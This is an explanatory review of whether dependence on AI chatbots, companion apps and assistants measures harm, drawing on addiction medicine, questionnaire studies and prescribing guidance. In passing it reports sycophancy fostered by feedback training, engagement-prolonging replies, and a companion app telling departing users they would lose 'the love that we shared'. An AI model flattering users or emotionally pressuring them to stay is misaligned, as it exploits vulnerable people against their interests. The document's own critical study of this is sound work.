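# Dependence as a harm measure for AI systems that shape user behaviour

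## What dependence on an AI system means

A person depends on an AI system when, because of past use, losing it would cause them distress or difficulty they would not otherwise have faced. For example, they might grieve when a chatbot closes down, or take longer to write a report than they did before they had help. Researchers disagree about whether dependence is a good measure of the harm that AI systems do to their users.

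Three kinds of product are relevant to dependence on AI systems. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions and carry out tasks. Companion apps such as Replika offer chatbots built for friendship, romance or emotional support. Recommender feeds show each user a stream of content that an algorithm has selected and ordered for them. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US survey estimates that 10% of adults turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

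Writers on the subject often use its main terms interchangeably. The table fixes a meaning for each.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Regular use of something to meet a need, with no implication of harm | A commuter checks a traffic app every morning |
| Dependence | A state, produced by past use, in which losing the thing brings a cost the person would not otherwise have faced | A driver who has followed spoken directions for years gets lost in their own city when the phone dies |
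| Tolerance | Needing more of something to get the same effect | A coffee drinker needs three cups where one used to do |
| Withdrawal | Temporary symptoms that appear when use stops, because the person had adapted to it | The coffee drinker gives it up and has headaches for a few days |
| Problematic use | Use that disrupts a person's life, whether or not it amounts to addiction | A student watches videos until three in the morning and misses classes, but stops without trouble before exams |
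| Addiction | Impaired control over use that continues despite serious harm | A gambler swears off betting, loses the rent money and is back the next day |

Dependence that a system's design or behaviour caused or deepened is called induced dependence.

### Why medicine separates dependence from addiction

A body can adapt to a drug while the patient keeps full control over taking it. *What's in a Word?* (O'Brien, Volkow and Li, 2006) describes how this happens with opiates. In an animal that has never had the drug, adaptation starts after the first dose, so the second has a weaker effect. After several days of use, stopping suddenly causes withdrawal, and its course varies with the dose and the length of treatment. Antidepressants and beta-blockers also produce physical dependence. Addiction results from different adaptations and is marked by a person's inability to refrain from taking the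 drug, however much it harms them.

Dependence and addiction can each occur without the other. *Drug dependence is not addiction* (Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman, 2021) reports that nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes dependent, but only about 8% or fewer of patients on long-term opioids for pain become addicted. People coming off the antidepressant paroxetine may have withdrawal symptoms, but they do not crave the drug or go back to it once they have tapered off. Stopping cocaine, by contrast, causes no vomiting or sweating, but it does lead to severe craving and frequent relapse. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, accordingly tells prescribers that dependence is not in itself a reason to withhold a medicine. Dependence starts to matter clinically when the patient needs to cut down or stop. According to Szalavitz and colleagues, it can do harm without addiction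 when severe withdrawal keeps a patient on a medicine that no longer helps.

Dependence has a narrower meaning in medicine than in the table. NICE characterises it by both tolerance and withdrawal, and the lost driver has neither.

The DSM, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, called addiction "dependence" for 26 years. O'Brien sat on the committee that revised the manual in the 1980s. Its members agreed that the condition was compulsive drug-seeking but disagreed about what to call it. Some thought "addiction" would add to the stigma on patients, while others preferred it because it distinguished the disorder from normal physical adaptation. The committee chose "dependence" by a single vote. The 1987 edition then had to specify that surgical patients who develop tolerance and withdrawal on prescribed opioids, with no sign of impaired control, do not have the disorder (Robinson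 and Adinoff, 2016, *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders*).

In 2006, O'Brien, Volkow and Li called the choice of the word "dependence" for addiction "a serious mistake". Doctors who saw tolerance and withdrawal inferred addiction and withheld pain relief. Some patients went without treatment because they feared addiction.

DSM-5 dropped this use of "dependence" in 2013. The work group responsible, chaired by O'Brien, explained its reasons in *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders*. Data from more than 200,000 study participants indicated that the old criteria for "abuse" and "dependence" reflected one underlying condition, so the group merged them into a single "substance use disorder" graded by severity. It also decided that tolerance and withdrawal alone do not count as a disorder in a patient taking a drug under medical supervision. The manual's editors did not bring back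 "addiction" as a diagnosis because they thought its definition was uncertain and its connotations were negative.

The older usage is still current outside the DSM. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, still defines alcohol dependence as a disorder of impaired control, and the UK government's *Draft UK clinical guidelines for alcohol treatment* use the same definition. Szalavitz and colleagues cite a check of the records of 520 American veterans who carried ICD codes for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7% showed clear signs of opioid use disorder, and nearly a fifth had no addiction problem and were taking opioids long term for chronic pain. Because of this ambiguity, a count of addicted patients based on those codes would have been badly wrong, and a count of "dependent" chatbot users could be wrong in the same way.

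### Emotional, cognitive and practical dependence

Research on AI has inherited the confusion between dependence and addiction. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review that maps the field without grading the quality of its studies, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) found 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use. Eight gave no definitions, and some treated dependence and addiction as synonyms. One team wrote in 2025 that the field now recognises AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another wrote in the same year that dependence is generally less severe than addiction.

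The reviewers sorted the remaining studies into three strands: sixteen on behavioural addiction or compulsive use, nine on cognitive reliance or over-reliance, and six on psychological and emotional dependence, with two studies counted in two strands each. They point out that the addiction strand is a theory about how use goes wrong, whereas the cognitive and emotional strands are dimensions that can occur together and that a study can examine under any theory. Sorting cases by what the system supplies helps in measuring harm, because that is what the person stands to lose.

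Emotional dependence means relying on an AI system for comfort, company and help managing feelings. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and Nguyen and colleagues note that some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

Cognitive dependence is reliance on an AI system for thinking and judgement. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in people's dealings with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), describes users who are supposed to supervise an agent but gradually stop because it has worked as expected for months. Repeated conversation is enough to produce emotional dependence, but cognitive dependence grows as agents do more on their own.

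Practical dependence means relying on an AI system to get things done. The review places it under cognitive reliance, but it deserves its own name because people can depend on a tool in this way without losing any skills. Several studies in the review describe tools that have become indispensable for daily tasks. For example, a shopkeeper who has run invoices through an assistant for two years still knows how to write one if the assistant fails, but the templates, customer details and routine are all inside the system. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, treats this kind of dependence as a functional adaptation in which people build a tool into their work to save effort or do better, though they may get less practice.

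### Why AI systems raise the question

Few people regard dependence on calculators or search engines as a safety problem. The case for treating AI differently begins with how developers build it. They tune chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Nguyen and colleagues note that this can create an incentive to shape what users believe. It can also favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to mirror the user's opinions and agree too readily. Dagnino and colleagues worry that a partner who almost never objects makes human company seem like hard work.

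Commercial incentives also encourage dependence, since a company usually earns more when people come back. Chalkidis and Søgaard have noticed that recent assistants tend to end long answers with an offer to say more, which they interpret as an attempt to prolong the conversation. They call the observation anecdotal, and an assistant designed only to be helpful might well make the same offer.

The other difference is that an AI system changes the behaviour its makers later use to judge it. A drug's molecule stays the same however often a patient refills the prescription, but a chatbot's developer can treat return visits as evidence of quality and tune the next version towards whatever produced them. Some users may come back because they have fallen out of the habit of drafting their own letters or ringing a friend. If their visits are counted as satisfaction, the next version will do more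 of whatever weakened the habit, even if nobody intends it. Developers therefore have a motive and a mechanism for producing dependence, but evidence is needed to establish how much they actually produce.

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI safety research has largely ignored the problem. They searched the technical documentation of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Developers regularly discussed hate speech, violent and sexual content, cyberattacks, weapons and factual errors, but gave far less attention to addiction and deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill through lack of practice. They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten concerned threats to cognition or mental health. Two of those were about addiction and none was about deskilling.

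They suggest five reasons for the gap:

- companies attend first to risks that the law already covers;
- firms have little commercial reason to discourage use;
- a toxic sentence is easy to point to, while a fading skill is hard to spot early on;
- researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress;
- academic work follows the industry's agenda.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say that this list rests heavily on their own perception. Their counts are more reliable, though a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and most work on these questions appears in psychology and human-computer interaction, where the scoping review found 21 studies from 2025 alone. The neglect is therefore real among people who build and test models, but less marked elsewhere. It also doesn't show how large a harm is. They concede that most of the studies they cite are one-off self-report surveys,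 which cannot separate the system's effect from problems the person already had. They also call emotional dependence a symptom of addiction, which repeats the confusion between dependence and addiction that medicine spent decades undoing.

### What a harm measure must supply

A measure of dependence needs a definition that identifies the right people, but current definitions identify different people. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but as a group those 74 did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, defines dependency more narrowly than ordinary speech does. It does not count heavy technical use, exchanges of a hundred messages or affection for the chatbot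 as dependency if the person still functions independently. Many of the young adults who call themselves dependent could fall outside this definition.

Dependence also has to be defined by comparison with life without the system, which can mean either losing the system or never having adopted it. Suppose a translator takes 10 minutes to finish a page with an AI system and 40 minutes when it is down, but would take 30 if she had never adopted it. Compared with never adopting it, reliance saves her 20 minutes a page when the system works, and dependence adds 10 minutes a page when it doesn't. On time alone, she is worse off only if the system is down for more than two thirds of her pages, so she is dependent but probably much better off. With insulin, the reliance is vital but there is little or no dependence in the sense used here, because a diabetic who loses it falls gravely ill but would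 have been just as ill if insulin had never existed. Doctors and patients would still say that the diabetic "depends" on it.

The DSM-5 work group found that its criteria had "no natural threshold" and picked a cut-off that kept the number of diagnoses close to the previous level. With AI, a threshold is harder to set for some types of reliance than for others. Nguyen and colleagues observe that when people use a system to make decisions, researchers can say reliance went too far if the person accepted a wrong output. There is no similar test for how much comfort is too much. In 114 conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users, the team found at least one behaviour linked to emotional over-reliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. A threshold set at the first sign of over-reliance would therefore flag six times as many conversations as one set at observable harm. The harm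 figure may be too low, since a transcript shows only the harm that comes up in it.

The last requirement is a way to tell what the system caused. Across four studies in the scoping review, people with more compulsive AI use were also more depressed, but Dagnino and colleagues stress that it is unclear which causes which. Unhappy people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people unhappier, or both. To establish induced dependence, an investigator must also separate the effects of the design from those of any equally useful product, for instance by giving randomly chosen users a version without the suspect feature.

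There are five competing views of what dependence on an AI system means. Addiction specialists look for a disorder in which a person has lost control over their use and their life suffers as a result. A second view, drawn from the prescribing of medicines, is that dependence is an expected effect of some worthwhile products, and that the wrong lies in failing to warn people or help them stop. Behavioural economists compare how much people use a product with how much they would choose to use it if they decided in advance. Researchers who study skill loss take the system away and test how well people perform. Critics of these four views argue that much so-called AI dependence is sensible delegation, no more an illness than using a calculator, and that only real impairment, loss of control or distress should count.

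## Dependence as a disorder, and the questionnaires built on that view

Addiction specialists care more about whether someone can stop using a chatbot when it harms them than about how often they use it. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a review of the clinical literature, retells the case of a 50-year-old man with a history of depression but none of addiction. He had given ChatGPT the looks and personality of an idol, and through daily role-play he created five virtual lovers, all versions of her. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two characters who resembled caring sisters and ruled out romantic themes. He improved over the next ten days.

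The damage to his sleep and work showed that he had a problem. A measure of time would not have, because plenty of people watch two hours of television a day without trouble. Naming the pattern can help someone like him recognise it and ask for help, and can tell a doctor what to look for. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, accept that nobody should treat everyday habits as illness, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms users. For now, a name helps a chatbot user less than it would help a gambler. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use, only therapies for related problems, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, that might also work for it.

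A definition based on lost control and harm excludes most users. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, point out that psychiatry has never recognised needing a tool as an addiction in itself. A shopkeeper who can't send invoices without an AI assistant doesn't have a disorder, even though they would have a bad week if it failed.

### The criteria for gaming, and the components model

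Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists an AI disorder, so researchers start from conditions that look similar. ICD-11 includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The current DSM includes gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research. Many researchers also use psychologist Mark Griffiths's components model, which describes six features of behavioural addictions (addictions to an activity instead of a substance). The table matches features from these three sources by the kind of problem they describe, using Shen and colleagues' summaries.

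| Problem | ICD-11 gaming disorder | DSM-5 proposal for internet gaming disorder | Griffiths's components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Impaired control | Loss of control | Relapse: being unable to cut down |
| Other activities | Gaming takes priority over interests and daily life | Loss of interests | Conflict with other parts of life |
| Harm | Continuing despite negative consequences | Continuing despite known problems; functional loss | Covered partly by conflict |
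| Thoughts | | Preoccupation | Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts |
| Adaptation | | Tolerance; withdrawal | Tolerance; withdrawal |
| Mood | | Escapism | Mood modification |
| Secrecy | | Deceiving others about time spent | |

An ICD-11 diagnosis of gaming disorder requires all three features, typically over 12 months. The DSM-5 proposal requires any five of nine criteria within 12 months.

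These rules can classify the same person differently. A 15-year-old might think about a game all day, want ever longer sessions, sulk when the console is off, play to forget about exams and lie to his parents about the hours. He would meet five of the nine DSM-5 criteria. But if he also passes his exams, keeps his friends and stops when he decides to, he would have none of the three ICD-11 features. To guard against this, DSM-5 also requires clinically significant impairment or distress. A clinician can judge that in an interview, but a questionnaire that only adds up symptoms does not measure it.

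DSM-5 does not treat tolerance and withdrawal as signs of a disorder in patients who take a drug under medical supervision, yet both are criteria in the gaming proposal and in Griffiths's model. A researcher who builds an AI questionnaire from either list therefore includes signs of ordinary adaptation in a measure of addiction.

### From gaming criteria to AI questionnaires

Researchers usually build these questionnaires by writing a large pool of statements, such as "I feel restless when I can't use it", and asking people how far they agree with each. Then they run a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike. Each group is a factor, and a statement's loading on a factor measures how strongly it is related to that factor. They drop statements with weak loadings and check the shorter version on new respondents.

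Sun and colleagues converted the nine DSM-5 gaming criteria almost directly into a questionnaire on AI use. They wrote statements based on the criteria, existing AI questionnaires and interviews, and gave them to people in China and the United States. Answers from 1,508 respondents supported a version with 31 statements in nine groups, one for each criterion. The team then took the statement with the highest loading from each group and tested these nine on another 1,426 people. After grouping respondents with similar answers, they estimated the prevalence of problematic use at 5–10%. They called it "problematic use" to avoid assuming that they were measuring an addiction.

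Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) made more changes to Griffiths's model when they developed the scale in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*. They replaced his six components with four dimensions: salience, excessive dependency, mood modification and functional impairment. Eight experts reviewed 36 draft statements and removed 12 as repetitive or unclear. They kept "Life would feel unbearable without GAI tools in my daily routine" and cut another statement that meant nearly the same. A factor analysis of answers from 429 students removed six more, and answers from a further 490 students confirmed the remaining 18.

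This version no longer has separate dimensions for tolerance, withdrawal and relapse. It does have one for "excessive dependency", which means relying on AI for mental or practical tasks and making less effort oneself. That is closer to cognitive dependence than to anything in Griffiths's list, so a student who has AI do her reading gets a higher addiction score whether or not she could stop. Among the 803 students who took the finished scale, daily users scored higher than the others on all four dimensions.

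According to Vasiliu, one short questionnaire on AI addiction is adapted from an earlier one about the messaging app WeChat, and another adapts five symptoms of smartphone addiction. A third has one item each for preoccupation, loss of control, escape, tolerance, withdrawal and conflict, which is nearly the same as Griffiths's list. Vasiliu counts at least seven instruments, each with only a few studies behind it, and warns that scales modelled on older addictions may find an addiction to AI because of how researchers wrote the questions. The section on the case against counting reliance as harm discusses this objection.

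### The Generative AI Dependency Scale

The best documented of these instruments is the Generative AI Dependency Scale, which Goh (2025) introduced in *Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, a master's thesis at Singapore Management University. A journal version followed. According to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026), the scale's developers combined behavioural addiction theory with self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. On this account, people may turn to AI when those needs go unmet.

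The developers began with 30 items drawn from research on internet and smartphone addiction. They reworded them to suit systems that write text and help with decisions. Over six studies with 1,333 participants in the United States and Singapore (the thesis gives 1,223), they cut the list to 11 items in three factors:

- cognitive preoccupation, meaning that the person keeps thinking about generative AI and feels an urge to use it (three items);
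- negative consequences, meaning that heavy use harms the person's performance or their belief in their own abilities (four items);
- withdrawal, meaning discomfort or distress when access is limited (four items).

Respondents rate each of the 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers commonly average the ratings. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency* gives the example "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI", and *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students* gives "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI". The second statement would also be true of someone who asks a chatbot for advice, checks it and makes better decisions as a result.

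An average score doesn't show which kind of problem a person has. Suppose one respondent strongly agrees with all four withdrawal items and strongly disagrees with the other seven. Her score is (4 × 5 + 7 × 1) ÷ 11, or about 2.45. A second respondent gets the same score by strongly agreeing with the four items on negative consequences and strongly disagreeing with the rest. The first gets irritable during an outage but is otherwise fine, while the second's work is getting worse, though he wouldn't miss the system if he lost access to it. An addiction specialist would worry more about him, and would want to know whether he had tried to use it less. The scale has no separate factor for failed attempts to cut down, although impaired control comes first in the ICD-11 definition.

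#### Why the scale omits tolerance

The developers left out tolerance because, as Alkan and colleagues explain, growing efficiency with generative AI need not follow the pattern seen in other addictions. A new chatbot user might ask it two questions a day and, a year later, have it draft whole reports. Her use has risen many times over because she has found more things to do with it, but the two questions still get good answers. A statement about rising use can't distinguish her from someone who needs ever longer conversations to feel the same comfort.

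Other researchers have kept tolerance or something close to it. The nine-item scale by Sun and colleagues includes it as a dimension because the gaming criteria do. Zhang, Leng and Xu's questionnaire counts "I use GAI more frequently" towards dependence, along with copying AI output unchanged to save time. Shen and colleagues found no tolerance of the usual kind in the Reddit posts they studied, but they did see people broaden their use by opening more conversations at once or turning to chatbots for new kinds of support. They suggest that this might be a form of tolerance, and note that gamers also rarely describe needing more time. But people find new uses for any good tool, so broadening would be evidence of tolerance only if the earlier uses had stopped satisfying them.

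The developers also dropped mood regulation, arguing that it overlapped too much with negative consequences. This is harder to follow, because a person can use a chatbot to calm down before a job interview and suffer no bad consequence.

So the scale's "dependency" mixes signs of ordinary adaptation with harm, and a high average could reflect either.

The scale does give consistent results. Its internal consistency (how well answers to different items agree) was 0.92–0.93 out of 1, and scores a week apart correlated at 0.87. Goh found that people with higher scores were lonelier, procrastinated more, and did worse on critical thinking and task performance. These associations don't show that high scorers have a disorder, or that AI caused it. Alkan and colleagues found the same three factors among 640 people in Turkey, but 48 of them said they did not use AI. It is hard to know what a non-user's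 answers about withdrawal mean.

### Three scales with different contents

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is closer to what a clinician would ask. Its 11 items cover preoccupation, loss of control and impaired functioning. When its developers tested it on 1,040 adults in Taiwan, higher scores were associated with more time on ChatGPT and with depression. Comparing scores between studies needs care because Vasiliu reports a four-point response scale with totals from 11 to 55, but eleven four-point answers can total at most 44.

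The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items, which respondents rate from 1 to 7. Barrios, Torales and colleagues translated it into Spanish and gave it to 200 students in Paraguay (*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, 2026). Most of the students used chatbots mainly to clear up questions about their studies, and only 5% mainly for emotional support. The average total was 21.84 out of 56, and the most common answer on every item was "strongly disagree". Students who screened positive for anxiety scored about three points higher than other students, but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, type of university and field of study. They found no significant link between dependence scores and depression.

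This scale has no clinical cut-off. A student who scores 40 is more dependent, by this measure, than one who scores 30, but no score marks the start of a disorder. Researchers can use such a scale to compare groups or follow people over time, but they would have to invent a cut-off to report what percentage of students are "dependent".

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, set out to measure how strongly people bond with conversational AI, without deciding whether the bond is good or bad. They interviewed 52 Chinese users who were emotionally involved with an AI, turned their accounts into statements, and surveyed 673 people. The resulting inventory has 20 items in four groups:

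- emotional realism, the sense that the AI's care is genuine;
- separation anxiety, distress at the thought of losing the AI;
- emotional investment, such as confiding in the AI or comforting it;
- romantic intimacy.

People who saw AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who saw it as a confidant averaged 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17. People with higher scores also tended to report greater meaning and optimism after talking to the AI. A clinician who read a high score as a symptom would count as harm what many of these users described as a benefit. As with the other scales, though, people were judging their own experience at a single point in time.

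### One respondent, two results

Suppose a tax adviser called Ines keeps an assistant open all day and uses it for almost every piece of work. She has no feelings for it. On the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale she might answer like this:

| Statement, paraphrased from the Spanish | Ines's rating, 1–7 |
|---|---|
| I would feel anxious or uncomfortable if I couldn't use AI chatbots | 5 |
| I need to open them before I start work | 7 |
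| Without them I would struggle to get the information I need | 6 |
| I turn to them even for tasks I could easily do alone | 6 |
| I would rather spend time with them than with people or on other activities | 1 |
| I keep them running in the background | 7 |
| I spend more and more time using them | 5 |
| Life without them would be uncomfortable | 6 |
| **Total** | **43 out of 56** |

Ines's total is almost twice the average among the Paraguayan students. On the affective bonding inventory, she strongly disagrees with 18 of the 20 statements. She gives a 4 to feeling upset when the AI fails to understand her and a 2 to sharing her joy with it when she finishes something. Her 24 points average 1.2 per statement, well below even the people who regard AI as a tool. So Ines scores as highly dependent on the first scale, yet the second shows almost no bond with the system she uses all day. A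 man in love with an AI companion he talks to only at bedtime could get the opposite results.

An addiction specialist couldn't tell from either result whether Ines has a disorder, because neither scale has an item about failed attempts to cut down or about damage to work, health or relationships. She meets none of the three ICD-11 features if she works well, shuts her laptop at six and spends her evenings with friends. But with the same 43 points, she might meet all three if she has missed deadlines because she can't stop asking the assistant for one more check, and has twice deleted it and reinstalled it the same day.

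Surveys of whole populations have the same weakness. One study in Vasiliu's review put AI dependence at 17% of Chinese adolescents, rising to 24% a semester later, and another found addictive patterns in 33% of a group of Zimbabwean undergraduates. Sun and colleagues arrived at 5–10%. The studies differed in their participants, questions and criteria for dependence, so nobody can say how much of the gap reflects real differences in use.

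### People who say they are addicted

A questionnaire can miss what a clinician most wants to know, so it is useful to read people's accounts in their own words. Shen and colleagues collected such accounts for a study at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They searched 14 Reddit forums for material about chatbot addiction posted between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, and found 794 posts and comments. They kept the 334 in which people described their own addiction, and three researchers sorted these by theme.

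Most of the entries the team could classify fell into three types. In the 125 entries classed as Escapist Roleplay, people were absorbed in fictional worlds and characters they had built with a chatbot. Some had struggled with excessive daydreaming for years and found that the chatbot made it far more vivid. Another 86 entries described a Pseudosocial Companion, a chatbot that people treated as a friend or partner, often when they were lonely. One of these users objected to Character.AI telling people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". The last type, with only 13 entries, was the Epistemic Rabbit Hole, in which people kept asking questions long after doing so had begun to interfere with their lives.

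The researchers think all three attract users in the same way, by letting them get almost exactly what they want with very little effort. They call this the "AI Genie".

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Among those 197, the most common were:

- salience, in 55%;
- conflict with work, study or other activities, in 32%;
- difficulty managing emotions, in 24%;
- relapse, in 23%;
- withdrawal, in 19%;
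- mood modification, in 14%.

One person reported nearly everything on the list. The researchers paraphrase this person as saying, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it". The person had also lost interest in old hobbies and found that only chatting with the AI relieved the stress. Most entries covered far less of the list. Conflict appears in 19% of all 334 entries and relapse in 13%. The true figures among these users could be higher, because someone writing a short post about a chatbot may leave out problems such as a failed exam.

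The team concludes that chatbot addiction has the defining characteristics of a behavioural addiction. They used Griffiths's components as a guide when they labelled the symptoms, which made some agreement with his model likely. It did not guarantee full agreement, and one component, tolerance, was missing. None of the three people who labelled the entries was a clinician, and nobody interviewed the users or checked their accounts.

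The sample is a more serious limitation. The researchers searched Reddit for posts about chatbot addiction, and everyone in the sample had decided that they were addicted and chosen to write about it, so the 334 entries cannot show how common addiction is among chatbot users. The study also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as much and felt fine. Loneliness appears in 23 entries, but the study cannot show whether lonely people are more likely to become addicted or whether many chatbot users are lonely. It does give good reason to believe that some people want to stop and find that they can't, which is the pattern that concerns addiction specialists.

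It also contains some early evidence on whether distinguishing the types helps. Seventy-nine entries rated a way of recovering. Simply trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Role-players did better with substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or taking up a hobby their characters had. All four companion users who tried to build relationships with real people found it helpful, but none of the three role-players who tried it did. Seven entries are far too few to guide treatment, but they suggest a difference that clinicians could test in a trial.

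## Dependence as an expected effect that users must be warned about

A patient who takes diazepam for anxiety exactly as prescribed can still feel ill on stopping it. An addiction specialist would find no disorder, because the patient never lost control of their use. A prescriber would ask whether anyone had warned the patient and whether the patient had a plan for coming off the drug. On the prescriber's view, dependence is a normal drawback of some worthwhile products, and the supplier does wrong by hiding it or by leaving people to deal with it alone.

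NICE sets out this approach in NG215, its guideline on prescribing for adults. The guideline covers opioids, benzodiazepines such as diazepam, sleeping pills known as Z-drugs, and gabapentinoids, which treat nerve pain and anxiety. Before a patient starts any of these, the prescriber should explain that dependence is "an expected effect" and "not a reason in itself to avoid the medicine".

NG215 also covers antidepressants, although NICE's committee does not regard them as dependence-forming. Prescribers still owe patients the same reviews and gradual dose reduction because stopping antidepressants can cause withdrawal symptoms. A chatbot company could likewise owe its users a decent way to stop using the chatbot before researchers agree on whether those users are "dependent".

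### From the first prescription to the last

Before prescribing one of these medicines, a doctor should discuss and offer every suitable alternative, including treatments without drugs and waiting to see whether the problem passes. They should also check for anything that raises the risk of problems, such as a mental health diagnosis or past drug misuse. NICE tells prescribers not to withhold a medicine because of just one of these factors. By the same reasoning, the maker of a companion app would still accept lonely users but take more care over what it told them.

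The prescriber should then tell the patient how hard it might be to stop, and that missed doses may cause withdrawal. NICE wants prescribers to explain this in conversation and in writing, because studies found that patients and professionals gave different accounts of what the professionals had said. The prescriber and patient also agree a written plan that records what the medicine is for, how they will judge whether it works, how long treatment might last and when they will next review it.

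Prescribers must keep the risk down as well as describe it. They should start with a low dose and look for the lowest one that works. If the benefit fades, they should not automatically prescribe more. The committee thinks that tolerance is rarely the cause, and that a bigger dose makes harmful prescribing more likely.

During treatment, doctor and patient meet regularly to weigh the benefits against the harms. Warning signs of dependence include running out of a medicine early, asking repeatedly for more, and reporting that it no longer works as well. NICE doesn't fix how often these reviews should happen. The committee found no evidence on the question and relied on its own experience.

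Doctors should raise the subject of stopping when the medicine no longer helps, when it does more harm than good, or when the patient wants to stop. Except in emergencies, nobody should stop abruptly. For most of these medicines, NICE suggests making each cut proportional to the current dose, so the cuts get smaller. For example, a patient who starts on 20 mg and cuts the dose by a tenth each time goes to 18 mg, then 16.2 mg, then about 14.6 mg. If the symptoms become intolerable, the next cut is delayed. Studies of benzodiazepines and antidepressants found that gradual reduction works better than sudden stopping, and the NICE committee extended that finding to the other medicines. Comparisons of different reduction speeds were inconclusive.

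When a patient sleeps badly after giving up a sleeping pill, the prescriber also has to work out whether this is withdrawal or the old insomnia returning. NICE advises prescribers to suspect withdrawal when symptoms start soon after a dose is cut, when they feel different from the original illness or more intense, or when they are new. The same question arises when a lonely person gives up a companion app. If they end up as lonely as they were before they downloaded it, the app was helping and they have lost that help. Dependence would show up as something worse, such as panic at bedtime in someone who used to fall asleep without trouble.

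### Warnings that mix dependence with addiction

In January 2026 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced a new warning for packets of benzodiazepines, Z-drugs and gabapentinoids: "May cause addiction, dependence, and withdrawal reactions". A review had found that the existing wording did not convey how large the known risks were. The regulator also advises professionals to agree a strategy for ending treatment before starting it, in *Improving Information Supplied with Gabapentinoids (Pregabalin/Gabapentin), Benzodiazepines and Z-Drugs*.

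Clark criticises the new warnings in *New UK Benzo Guidelines Perpetuate Stigma and Enable Prescribed Harm*, an article on an advocacy site. Clark quotes Mark Horowitz, who co-wrote the *Maudsley Deprescribing Guidelines* and calls the update "conceptually confused and clinically inadequate". The patient leaflets emphasise recognising addiction and list withdrawal effects among its possible signs. Horowitz thinks this distracts doctors from dependence and withdrawal, which harm far more people.

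The MHRA's own text supports the complaint about confusion. It tells patients that being physically dependent does not necessarily mean being addicted, but then lists withdrawal after sudden stopping among the signs of addiction and misuse. A patient who has followed the prescription and feels dreadful after missing a week could easily conclude that they are an addict. The charge of clinical inadequacy is weaker. The MHRA gives no tapering schedule, as Clark says, but it does refer prescribers to NG215. Clark also says that coming off safely can take years, whereas the MHRA speaks of weeks or months.

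American labels separate addiction from physical dependence better. In September 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a new boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for all benzodiazepines. One statement in the warning covers abuse, misuse and addiction. Another explains that continued use can lead to physical dependence, that stopping suddenly can cause life-threatening withdrawal, and that doctors should taper the dose. A chatbot notice would need the same separation. A user who reads only that an assistant "may be addictive" will probably think of compulsive gamblers and decide the warning doesn't apply to her, even if she can no longer do her job during an outage.

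### Which risks people are entitled to hear about

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided which risks a doctor must disclose. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and a small build, and her obstetrician knew of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician did not mention it because she considered serious injury to the baby very unlikely and thought that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

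The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court also said that whether a risk is material cannot be judged from percentages alone, and that doctors do not meet the duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or collecting a signature.

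The ruling concerns doctors, but its test is easy to apply to software. A widower choosing a companion app would probably care that the company could change it or shut it down at short notice. A shopkeeper would want to know whether she could move her templates and customer details from an invoicing assistant to another product. Neither would learn this by accepting long terms of service.

The part of the test about the particular patient is harder to apply. A company can often tell from a user's conversations that he is isolated, so it arguably should know that the risk of dependence matters more to him than to most people. But to act on that knowledge, it has to analyse intimate conversations, and many users would object.

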